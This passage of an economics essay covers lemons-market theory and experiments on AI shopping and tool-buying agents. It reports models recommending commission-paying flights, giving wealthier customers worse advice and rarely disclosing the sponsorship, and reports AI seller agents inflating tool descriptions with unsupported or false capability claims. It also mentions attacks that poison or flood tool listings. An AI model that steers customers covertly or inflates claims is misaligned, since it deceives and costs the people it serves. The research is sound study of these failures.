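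Some qualities are too expensive to prove but lead to failures that anyone can observe. For these cases, Grossman proposes a warranty that fully compensates the buyer, who then doesn't need to know the quality. If a $10 tool comes with a full refund and buyers notice every failure, an honest seller earns $4 and a cheat loses $1. If buyers notice only half of the failures, the cheat also earns $4 on average, and at any lower price it earns more than the honest seller. A refund can't exceed the price, so it is a weak deterrent when buyers often miss failures.

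### Signals that cost cheats more

Sellers can also spend money to show that they are honest, but this works only if the same signal costs dishonest sellers more. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) makes this argument about education. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

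The less productive workers don't get the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. Employers can then identify the more productive workers from their education, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

A polished listing fails Spence's test because it costs a dishonest seller no more than it costs an honest one, and language models make it cheap for both. Separating sellers in the tool market is also harder than separating workers in Spence's example, where both groups gain the same amount, 1, if employers take them for productive workers. At a price of $10, the seller of a working tool gains $4 from a buyer's trust, while the seller of a useless tool gains $9. A signal that separates them must cost the seller of the working tool less than $4 per sale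 and the seller of the useless one more than $9.

Honest sellers may not always need a signal. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct information about workers. Some good workers then skip the signal, and better-informed employers hire them. An agent that can test tools well might similarly find good ones that other buyers overlook.

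### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit can meet Spence's condition because an honest seller expects to get it back. Suppose the seller places an amount B with a third party and forfeits it if caught cheating, and that cheating is detected with probability d. At a price P, an honest seller earns P − 6 and a cheat earns P − 1 − dB on average. Honesty is more profitable when dB exceeds $5. If buyers detect half of all cheating, the deposit must exceed $10, which is what a working tool is worth.

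This is enough for a seller who could supply either kind of tool. A seller who has only a useless tool will stay in the market until dB exceeds P − 1, which is $9 at a price of $10.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if the seller could supply a working tool | Deposit needed if it has only a useless one, at a price of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than $5 | More than $9 |
| 50% | More than $10 | More than $18 |
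| 10% | More than $50 | More than $90 |
| 1% | More than $500 | More than $900 |

The deposit also has to cover the extra profit from every sale a dishonest seller can make before anyone catches it. If it sells 100 useless tools before the first check, it gains $500 more than an honest seller would, so a $10 deposit is too small to deter it even if detection is certain.

Mistaken accusations raise honest sellers' costs. If honest sellers lose their deposit 10% of the time and cheats lose theirs 50% of the time, cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 40 percentage points, so the deposit must exceed $12.50 to deter it. Honest sellers then lose more than $1.25 per sale on average and need a price above $7.25.

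Someone also has to check sellers' claims. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a design called a warrant, in which a seller stakes money on a claim and a buyer who successfully challenges it receives the stake minus a fixed fee. This gives buyers a reason to check, but only if enough sellers cheat. If a check costs $2 and a successful challenge pays $12, checking is worthwhile only when more than one warranted tool in six is useless. If a warrant deterred all cheating, buyers would have no reason to check, and cheating could become profitable again. A registry could avoid this by paying for random checks itself.

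### Reputation and cheap identities

A seller that disappoints buyers risks its reputation and the future profits that depend on it. Akerlof noted that a brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by buying less in future. This threat works only if the seller expects to profit from those future sales. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which future prices stay above marginal cost, so sellers keep quality high to protect their profits.

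At a price of $8, an honest tool seller earns $2 per sale. Cheating once brings in an extra $5 but has a 50% chance of being detected, which would end all later sales. Honesty is more profitable if the seller expects more than five later sales. If competition pushes the price down to $6.10, the seller needs to expect more than 100. Very low prices can therefore be a bad sign when reputation is the buyer's only protection.

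Reputation also gives sellers less reason to behave well when they plan to leave the market. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers exited.

A seller that can return under a new name can cheat and stay in the market. The most it can lose is the cost of replacing its identity, including any sales it misses while the new name earns trust. In the example, with a detection rate of one half, that cost must exceed $10 to deter a single act of cheating, however valuable the old name was. Registering another account may cost far less. A seller that can discard its name after each complaint has as little reason to invest in a reputation for honest signals as the job seekers Spence described, who enter the market too rarely to build one.

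Deposits work better if the seller pays them in advance and can't withdraw them until buyers have had time to check, because changing names doesn't return the money. They fail if the seller only promises to pay a penalty later, or can withdraw the deposit and disappear. Changing names can also make fraud harder to detect. If buyers need to see several bad deliveries to distinguish fraud from honest error, a seller who changes its name after every second delivery may never give them enough evidence. If sellers with clean records get a discount on deposits and a new account counts as clean, a seller can also regain the discount by opening a new account.

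Buyers can respond by distrusting every newcomer, but this hurts honest newcomers, who may have to sell at a loss until they have a record. A registry could instead require proof of legal identity or a large entry deposit. These measures favour established sellers. Akerlof warned that institutions which solve the quality problem can concentrate power. The firms that control trusted names or registries could charge for access to buyers.

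### What only experiments can settle

These models assume that sellers exaggerate whenever it is profitable and that buyers take this into account, but AI agents might do neither. If half of all tools work, the basic model predicts that the market will close. Suppose instead that half of the sellers with useless tools write their listings with an AI model that won't make false claims, so the listings admit that the tools don't work. Two thirds of the tools described as working would then work, and buyers would pay up to $6.67 for one, enough to keep sellers of working tools in business. This honesty might not last under competition, because the sellers who lost sales could switch to an AI model that exaggerates.

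Theory also doesn't predict whether an AI buyer will ignore a claim it can't verify. In the same market, an agent that believed every listing might pay up to $10 for a tool worth $5 on average. An agent that distrusted everything would also make mistakes, because it would ignore test results and deposits that do separate good tools from bad ones. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies both sides of the problem in a market where AI agents write the descriptions of real data tools and other agents choose among them.

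## Experiments that change one product listing at a time

Researchers can test whether an AI agent discounts claims it can't check by showing it two equivalent products, adding such a claim to one of them, and counting how often the agent picks that product. The added claim is a seller cue, a feature of a listing that may sway a choice. If the agent ignores the cue, it should pick each product about half the time.

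Many models also have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. If the product with the cue always came first, researchers couldn't tell whether the cue or the position caused the agent's choice. They therefore put that product first in half of the trials, or shuffle a longer list at random. They may also attach the cue to each product equally often, in case one name or description is more attractive. Even then, an agent that chooses the product with the cue in 50% of two-product trials may have no preference or may always take the first product, so researchers have to look at the results for each position separately.

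### A mock shop with many products

Allouah and colleagues test agents in a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). An agent receives a shopping request and a page of products, such as toothpastes, and chooses one. Each listing has a title, price, star rating and number of reviews, and may carry tags that mark it as sponsored, scarce or the platform's "overall pick". The latest version covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and also tests agents that receive the products as plain text instead of a web page.

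Some of the tests are rationality checks with one clearly best answer, such as a page where one product is cheaper than the others and otherwise identical. Agents have become better at these tests. But passing them only shows that an agent can recognise a product that is at least as good as the rest in every respect. Most purchases involve a trade-off, for instance between a lower price and a better rating.

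Allouah and colleagues measured the trade-offs by randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags, then fitting a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score V. The score is the sum of separate contributions from the product's position, its tags, its rating, the logarithms of its price and review count, and the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product i is e^(Vᵢ) divided by the sum of e^V over all the products on the page. If a page has eight products with equal scores, each has a 12.5% chance. A tag that adds 0.7 to one product's score roughly doubles its e^V, because e^0.7 is about 2, so its chance rises to about 22%.

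The agents preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more often reviewed, but how strongly they did so varied sharply between models. A product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices, and it still affected them when the agents read plain text. In the 2025 version, moving a product from the bottom-right corner to the top row raised one agent's selection rate fivefold, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Different models favour different positions, so no single position is best for a seller or safest for a buyer.

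A "sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, while the platform's endorsement made them much more likely to. Findcraft's *AI Agents Penalise Sponsored Content. Now What?*, a company blog post about the 2025 models, reports a drop of 11–21% and a rise of 99–326%, so the endorsement roughly doubled to quadrupled a product's chances. Trusting a platform's recommendation more than a paid placement may be sensible, depending on why the platform recommends the product. Penalising labelled advertising also gives sellers a reason to look for unlabelled ways to influence agents.

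Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others completely. Which products they favoured depended on the model, and a model update could drastically change market shares. A company therefore can't assume that test results for its buyer agent still hold after an update.

Sellers can exploit these preferences too. Allouah and colleagues' seller agent raised a product's share of sales by 2.5 to 6 percentage points by making simple changes to its description, tailored to the shopper's query. With eight products on the page, the average share is 12.5%, so the gain equals between a fifth and a half of an average product's sales. This kind of rewriting is a form of generative engine optimization, which means writing content so that AI systems select or recommend it more often. Only one seller rewrote its listing in the experiment, though, and competitors who did the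 same might cancel out much of the advantage.

### Agents compared with human shoppers

The ACES results don't show whether people would react in the same way. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models with human shoppers in more than 80,000 experiments. Its system, ABxLab, intercepts web pages and alters them before the agent sees them. It can change a price or a rating, or insert a sentence designed to persuade, and then record what the agent does. Researchers can therefore run experiments on an existing website without building a new shop.

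Cherep and colleagues ran the comparison with the products unchanged, with ratings matched, and with both ratings and prices matched. Order, price and ratings all had substantial effects on the agents' choices. Five kinds of persuasive text also had substantial effects: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, scarcity, negative framing and incentives. The text shifted choices even between otherwise identical products. People were far less sensitive to all of these changes.

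This doesn't mean that people chose better. An agent that reliably picks the cheaper of two equivalent products is more sensitive to price than a distracted shopper, and its principal would want that. People may also have their own tastes, which would weaken the measured effect of any one change. The responses to order and to added sentences are more worrying, because a seller or platform can reorder listings or add sentences without improving the product.

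Cherep and colleagues also found that the models followed simple, brittle rules, and that a stated preference such as a tight budget worked almost like a hard rule. A principal can use this to limit overspending. But if an agent treats "keep it cheap" as an absolute rule, a seller may easily attract it with a low price on a useless product.

Pictures can also sway agents. Cherep and colleagues used an image-editing model to make plausible changes to images, and found edits that consistently shifted the choices of models that process images. The edits also shifted people's choices.

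### How much more an agent will pay

An agent that always picks the product with a bestseller claim when prices are equal might switch as soon as that product costs a dollar more, or it might accept a large premium. Comparing choices at equal prices therefore doesn't show how much money is at stake for the principal. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this by raising the price of the product with the cue. They define the cue's price-equivalent as the smallest percentage premium over the rival product at which the agent chooses the product with the cue half the time or less.

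Their experiments used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The two products in a pair had the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and differed only in name and in the wording of their neutral descriptions. The researchers added one sentence to one description and asked the model which product it would recommend to a customer, "Left" or "Right". They tested premiums of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%, usually with 24 trials for each pair at each premium. A typical test of one sentence on one model therefore took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials.

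They estimated the crossing point by drawing a straight line between the two nearest results. For example, suppose a product won 60% of choices at a 12% premium and 35% at 18%. Its share fell 25 points over that range and would have reached 50% after the first 10, so the price-equivalent would be 12 + 6 × 10/25, or 14.4%.

The main study consisted of 113,472 trials on seven models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the reference model and took the full set of tests. The table shows its results for headphones, restated for a product that costs $100.

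| Sentence added to the listing | Share of choices at equal price | Price-equivalent on a $100 product |
|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | $21.40 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | $19.80 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | $12.90 |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | $2.00 |
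| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | $1.60 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's listing: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | $22.30 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | $1.30 |
| "A popular choice." | 67% | $0.70 |

The first five sentences each won at least 95% of choices at equal price, as did the 10,000-customer claim when the rival's listing had a dull sentence of the same length. In an ordinary equal-price test, these six conditions would have looked about equally strong, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 product. If the product with the strongest claim cost $121.40 and its rival cost $100, the agent would still choose the more expensive product half the time, overpaying by an average of $10.70 per purchase.

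Equal-price tests can rank cues in the wrong order. The scarcity claim won more choices than the statement that nine in ten buyers keep the product, but GPT-4o would pay only $1.60 for the first and $22.30 for the second. The sentence about a serial number gives no useful information about the headphones, yet it won 99% of choices, presumably because the model had to choose and the products were otherwise equal. A near-perfect score at equal price may therefore show only how the model breaks ties.

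The strong effects came from the sentences' meaning, not just their length. Compared with the dull sentence of equal length, the 10,000-customer claim was still worth $10.60. On a $100 coffee machine, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth $21.60, while "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only $1.90.

Sellers could use such measurements to choose their words. For five headphone pairs, Buecheler and colleagues scored nine cues by price-equivalent, selected the best one for each pair and tested it again. The selected cue's price-equivalent averaged 13.3 percentage points above the mean of the nine. When they combined claims of popularity, expert approval and scarcity, they found no sign that the claims strengthened or weakened one another. But with only six product pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction.

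### Differences between models

A high price-equivalent can mean that a cue is persuasive or that the model responds little to price. In a simple model of the choice, the price-equivalent equals the cue's effect divided by the agent's sensitivity to price, so halving the sensitivity doubles the price-equivalent. To separate these explanations, Buecheler and colleagues also offered each model two identical products without cues and raised the price of one.

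| Model | Picks the dearer of two identical products at a 10% premium | "Over 10,000 customers" | "Over 100,000 customers" | "Audio experts" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | First place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | $12.90 | $21.40 | $19.80 | $22.30 | $1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | $10.40 | $14.00 | $8.40 | $1.60 | $14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | $1.80 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $7.60 | $1.20 |
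| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | $9.80 | $8.70 | $4.00 | $9.30 | $1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | $13.40 | $15.10 | $14.00 | $0 | $3.20 |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over $110 | over $110 | $1.90 | over $110 | over $80 |

The amounts are again premiums on a $100 product. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing headphones with a strong bestseller claim even when they cost more than twice as much as their rival. But it also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so its main problem is that price barely affects its choices. Buecheler and colleagues left the seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of the comparison because it chose the first product in about 97% of trials, regardless of what was in the listings.

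The last column gives the dollar value of being listed first, a position that the platform controls and the seller usually doesn't. For most of the models that pay attention to price, the first place was worth only a few dollars, so position bias mainly affects their choices between similar listings. The first place was worth much more with GPT-4o mini, and with Nova Micro a platform could sell it to a seller charging almost twice as much as everyone else.

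The largest amounts in these tables come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so they may be a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, had lower price-equivalents and avoided the scarce product, choosing it in only 19% of equal-price trials. Newer models may be harder to sway, but one model is weak evidence for a trend. The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim also varied a lot between products. The pooled figure was $1.80, but Claude Sonnet's figure for the median headphone pair was $10.

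Sellers' claims also swayed Jev, a newer kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, in the same tests in September 2026. Jev would pay $15.40 more for a product with the 100,000-customer claim, but only $1.50 more for one with the experts' recommendation and nothing extra for the more positive description of returns. Its results also depended on the format of the listings. The 10,000-customer claim was worth $2.00 when the listings were ordinary text and $10.80 when they were structured data.

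The number of trials makes these results look more precise than they are, and the broad ranking of cues is more reliable than any exact percentage. Every headphone figure comes from six pairs of products, and GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% for one pair to more than 26% for another. Rewording the question changed the price-equivalent of the strongest claim by up to 8 points. Twelve truthful rewrites of one listing that already contained a popularity claim and a scarcity claim had price-equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%.

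### When a claim is information

If 10,000 people really bought a pair of headphones, that is some evidence that the headphones work, and an agent that favours them may be doing what a careful shopper would do. When two products have the same price, even very weak evidence is a good reason to prefer one, so a success rate of 100% doesn't show that the agent is biased. Buecheler and colleagues accept this, and describe the price-equivalent as a measure of influence without claiming that every influence is irrational.

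If good headphones are worth $40 more to the principal than mediocre ones, paying a $12.90 premium for the bestseller claim makes sense only if a product with the claim is at least 32 percentage points more likely to be good than one without it. If half of all products are good and half carry the claim, about 66% of the good products and 34% of the mediocre ones would have to carry it. That might be true in a shop that checks sales figures. If any seller can make the claim without proof, it is worth nothing as evidence of quality.

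Buecheler and colleagues treated every cue as true, but the models received only a sentence in a product description, with no information about whether anyone had checked the claim. GPT-4o's different reactions to audio experts and coffee experts show that a claim's relevance affected its choices, but not that it assessed whether the claim was true. A dishonest seller can invent a relevant expert as easily as an irrelevant one. A useful follow-up would give an agent the same claim with and without independent proof and compare the price-equivalents. If the agent pays the same premium in both cases, it isn't using the claim sensibly as evidence. Researchers have also tested false credentials and reviews in simulated markets.

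Changes that leave the facts alone are better evidence of bias. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same return rate, yet GPT-4o would pay $22.30 more on a $100 product for the positive version. That is a lot to pay even if the wording is a weak clue to quality, since a seller with a good product would rarely choose to mention returns. Not every change of wording affected GPT-4o, which was indifferent between "25%" and "1 in 4", and between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10.

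Position can also be informative outside the experiments, because a good search engine puts suitable products near the top. The experiments used a random order, but the agents could not know this. Preferring the first result may be reasonable in an honest shop, but it may cost buyers money where sellers can buy the top place. Whether a response counts as a bias depends partly on who controls the cue and what it costs them to provide it.

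### When the agent's provider favours a seller

An agent's provider may also earn money when the agent makes a particular choice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle this conflict of interest. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose provider earned a commission from certain airlines. The provider's instructions, which the customer doesn't normally see, suggested giving priority to those airlines but didn't require it. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's opinion of particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

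Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. If the cheap flight costs $200 and the sponsored one $390, an agent that books the sponsored flight half the time overpays by $95 on average.

Customers who seemed wealthy got worse advice. Wu and colleagues added details to the requests that suggested the customer's occupation and circumstances. On average, the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to 64% of privileged customers and 49% of disadvantaged ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models may have inferred that richer customers mind the cost less, but the customers hadn't said so, and the cheaper flight was available to both groups.

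These results seem to contradict ACES, where a "sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. The results probably differ because the information came from different sources. In ACES, the tag was part of a listing, and the agents could treat it as a reason for caution. In the flight experiment, the company that ran the assistant asked it to favour sponsors, and developers train models to give such instructions considerable weight. An agent that resists advertising from sellers may therefore still relay advertising from its own provider.

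Wu and colleagues deliberately left the decision open, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying the provider. Whether recommending the more expensive flight counts as ordinary instruction-following or a fault in the model, the customer pays the higher fare. Scanning listings for suspicious text wouldn't help, because the problem isn't in the listing.

In a further test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship to customers 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to disclose it 98% of the time, although it had been one of the models least likely to favour the sponsor. When a customer asked for a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The models rarely lied about the facts of a flight, but some praised the sponsored option more warmly or left out prices that would have made it look bad.

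A customer can sometimes prevent this with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, using several prompts an ordinary user could write. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and eliminated them in the two OpenAI models. This suggests that the models could identify the better offer and that the form of the request strongly affected whether they recommended it. But the customer has to know to ask. When an agent buys without supervision, the principal would need to include the request in the agent's standing instructions, and a provider that profits from sponsorship has little reason to suggest it.

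### What forced choices leave out

In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, models had to pick one of two products. They couldn't decline both, look for a third, ask the customer a question or test anything. A real buyer agent that finds two indistinguishable pairs of headphones might search for independent reviews, which could make the bestseller claim irrelevant. It might also find many more claims of the same kind. The forced choice measures how a model reacts to a cue when it has almost no other information.

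Real products also differ in more ways than price. A cue worth $1.60 will rarely matter if the competing headphones differ by $30 and half a star. But a strong cue could make an agent buy a worse product at the same price, and the price-equivalent wouldn't show that loss because both products in the experiment were equally good. The experiments also don't show how often real sellers make such claims, or how much they raise their prices when the claims work. Multiplying a price-equivalent by a company's purchasing budget would therefore give a meaningless estimate of its losses.

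ACES offers a wider choice and ABxLab uses web pages, so both are closer to real shopping. But ACES still simplifies a lot. Allouah and colleagues note that their agents didn't read individual reviews or scroll through further results, had no information about the shopper's history, and named their chosen product instead of clicking through a purchase. None of these experiments follows a product after the sale, so they can't show whether an agent learns from a bad purchase.

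These experiments mostly used consumer goods with prices, ratings and specifications that an agent could compare. An agent choosing among tools may have little more than the seller's description, so the wording could matter more.

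## Experiments in which agents choose among tools

Researchers first tested how much the wording of a tool's listing matters by editing the descriptions of tools that do the same job. More recently, they let AI sellers rewrite the listings of real tools that differ greatly in what they can do.

### Equivalent tools with different descriptions

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents choose between tools with edited descriptions and tools with the original ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the tools with edited descriptions more than ten times as often. The edits included an assertive sentence, a claim about maintenance and examples of use. Tang and colleagues note that other researchers have built attacks that tune, poison or flood tool listings until agents prefer the attacker's tool.

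Agents also have preferences that no seller planned. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted real tools from the marketplace RapidAPI into ten groups of five. All the tools in a group could do the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting. The researchers generated 100 requests for each group and ran each request five times, with a different tool listed first each time.

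An unbiased agent would choose each of the five tools 20% of the time. Blankenstein and colleagues measured bias as the share of choices that would have to change to reach that even split, or ½ Σ|Pᵢ − 1/5|, where Pᵢ is tool i's share of choices. If an agent chooses one tool 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 40%. The seven models they tested had average biases of 25–37% toward particular tools and 17–50% toward particular positions in the list. Position mattered most in groups where no tool stood out.

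Most of the models favoured the same tools. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model chose similarly, so a principal who asks a second model to check the first one's choice may get the same preference again.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the meaning of the request. When they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, about a third of Gemini's choices shifted. But the seven features they examined explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity, and choices stayed uneven when they replaced names and descriptions with random text. Some of the preference may come from training. When they further trained a small Qwen3 model on text that repeatedly mentioned one tool, that tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to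 12.8%.

They also tested a remedy in which a small model removes the tools that can't handle the request and a program then picks one of the rest at random. The filter almost never let an unsuitable tool through, but it wrongly removed about 11% of the suitable ones. With the remedy, GPT-4.1 mini's choices became much more even.

Filtering tools by description and then choosing among them at random makes competition fairer among honest sellers of equally good tools, but it would do little against dishonest ones. The filter relies on sellers' descriptions, so a tool with a false description can pass it. A seller can also gain from random choice by listing one tool under several names. If five sellers have one listing each, each gets 20% of the purchases. If one of them adds four more names, that seller holds five of the nine listings and gets 56%.

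### Praise compared with facts

Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent influence on popularity, but they compared 50 existing tools that differed in many ways at once, which makes the effect of wording hard to isolate. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, isolated it by adding praise to one of two otherwise equivalent descriptions, and found a large effect.

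In each trial, an agent received a request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. The praise consisted of claims that nobody could check, including superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), claims of popularity, the approval of unnamed experts, and promises of delighted users. Neutral filler kept the two descriptions about the same length, and every trial ran with the listings in both orders. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and Wang fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data.

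Combining all four kinds of praise raised the tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. Wang had set aside three kinds of task until the analysis was final, and on these, praise added 35 percentage points with nano and 31 with mini.

Checkable facts, such as a weather tool's grid resolution and how often it updates, helped about as much as a single superlative. The facts added 28 points with nano and 40 with mini, while the superlative added 31 and 39. Checkable facts are riskier for a dishonest seller, because a customer can catch a false number. If buyers don't reward sellers for stating them, sellers have less reason to do so.

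Wang then tested whether praise could get the models to choose a tool that was unable to do the job. It never did when the tool didn't support the required region or language. For example, when a user wanted the forecast for Nairobi, neither model picked a praised tool that covered only the United States. The models did worse with numerical limits. For a task that involved a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 50% of trials without praise and in 80% with it. Across four tasks with numerical limits, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. For mini, which Wang tested on two of these tasks, the share rose from 0% to 21%, and all the errors were in web search. These errors cost a principal more than a biased choice between equally suitable tools, because the agent pays for a call that is bound to fail.

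When two listings were identical, their order affected the choice even more than praise had. Both models chose the first listing about 86% of the time. But in an earlier, less controlled set of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second 79% of the time.

### Warnings, labels and fixed fields

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. In the earlier experiments, Wang gave agents a choice between a tool with a sales-heavy description and one with a neutral description, and compared three kinds of disclosure: a warning in the agent's standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners, a "Sponsored" label on the sales-heavy tool, and a three-star "commercial partner" rating on the same tool. For three consumer tasks, the table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the sales-heavy tool.

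| Model | No disclosure | Warning | "Sponsored" label | Three-star rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 74% | 68% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 99% | 65% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 88% | 58% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 51% | 34% | 48% |

The warning clearly changed the choices of only one model, Claude. But it was quite a weak warning, since it didn't tell the agent which tools were commercial partners, or to ignore praise and compare what the tools could do. A more specific instruction might work better, but Wang didn't test one. The label probably worked better than the warning because it pointed to a particular listing. Someone has to apply the label honestly, though, and a tool wouldn't carry one if its seller praised it without paying for placement.

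Changing the listing's format helped more in some cases. Wang moved each tool's limit from the running text to a separate field, such as "Maximum recipients per message: 500". For tasks with numerical limits, nano then chose the capable tool in 75% of trials, up from 49%, even though the praise remained in its own field. Without the praise, it did so in 88%. For mini, the separate field made no clear difference, but removing the praise raised correct choices from 87% to 100%.

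Wang concludes that registries should put capabilities in fields, hide sales text from agents when they choose, and shuffle the order of listings. These recommendations are sensible, but sellers could enter false information in the fields, and the experiments used only true information.

Sellers won't give up praise voluntarily, because a seller that stops alone loses most of its sales. Wang estimates that praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23 with nano. If two equal sellers both praise their tools, each gets half of the purchases. If only one stops, its share falls by 46 percentage points, to 1 in 24, or about 4%. The two would also split the purchases equally if neither used praise.

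### A market of real tools

In this model of competition, praise wastes the sellers' effort but doesn't hurt buyers, because the tools are identical. Tang and colleagues studied tools that differ, taken from Apify, a store where programs can use data tools and pay for each use. They searched the store for "amazon" and "instagram", and for each platform selected the ten most used tools that met a few basic conditions, with at most one per vendor.

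Tang and colleagues then wrote 360 questions per platform by combining 30 targets with 12 fields. The targets were Amazon products or Instagram accounts, from famous to obscure, and the fields were pieces of information such as a product's price or an account's follower count. Before any agent made a choice, they ran every tool on every target and recorded which fields it returned, so they could look up whether a given tool would have answered a given question.

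The tools varied widely in how many questions they could answer. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and the second best 83%, while four answered none. Those four included two review collectors and a database of sellers' contact details, which may work well for other purposes. An agent that chose at random would have answered 28% of the Amazon questions, and one that always chose a suitable tool would have answered 98%. The figures for Instagram were 35% and 94%.

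Each tool had a seller agent. Before every round, the agent could rewrite the tool's description in at most 300 characters. It had access to the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of the tool's output. It also had access to the competitors' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its instructions were to get the tool selected more often, and they didn't mention honesty or exaggeration.

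The buyer agents were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer saw the ten descriptions in random order under code names and called one tool. Tang and colleagues tested five models as sellers, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model. Two platforms, two buyers and five seller models made 20 markets. Each market ran for one round with the vendors' own descriptions and 19 rounds with the sellers' rewrites.

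### How to count inflated claims

A seller can make a false claim because it is dishonest or because it doesn't know its product well. To separate these possibilities, Tang and colleagues compared each description with two kinds of evidence. A description's *claimed fields* are the ones it names, out of 12 possible fields. A claimed field is *unsupported* if it is missing from the output record that the seller saw. It is *overclaimed* if the tool returns it for fewer than half of the 30 targets, regardless of what the seller saw.

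Suppose a seller's description of an Amazon tool names five fields:

| Field named | In the seller's sample record? | Products for which the tool returns it | Unsupported? | Overclaimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | 30 of 30 | No | No |
| Rating | Yes | 27 of 30 | No | No |
| Brand | Yes | 9 of 30 | No | Yes |
| Stock | No | 21 of 30 | Yes | No |
| Bestseller rank | No | 0 of 30 | Yes | Yes |

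This description claims five fields. Two are unsupported and two are overclaimed, with the bestseller rank in both groups. The brand is overclaimed, but this is an honest mistake, since the sample record showed a brand. The stock claim is true for most products but unsupported, because the seller had no evidence for it in the record.

Unsupported claims are therefore an imperfect measure of dishonesty. A seller may also have kept a claim from the vendor's original description, and two tools never returned a usable record, so any field their sellers named would count as unsupported. But these problems were the same for all five seller models, so they can't explain large differences between the models.

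An AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked which fields each description named. The same model was also one of the five sellers, which might cast doubt on its judgments, but Claude Opus 5 agreed with 97% of its decisions in a sample from Amazon and 99% in one from Instagram. Both judges found the same large gap between seller models.

### What the sellers wrote

In all 20 markets, the sellers ended up claiming more fields than the vendors had claimed, which Tang and colleagues call toolflation. Accuracy also fell under every seller model. The vendors' own Amazon descriptions had an average of 0.4 overclaimed fields each. In the last five rounds, the average was 0.9 to 1.6 under Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Instagram, it rose from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 1.0 under the first four models and to 4.4 under Gemini.

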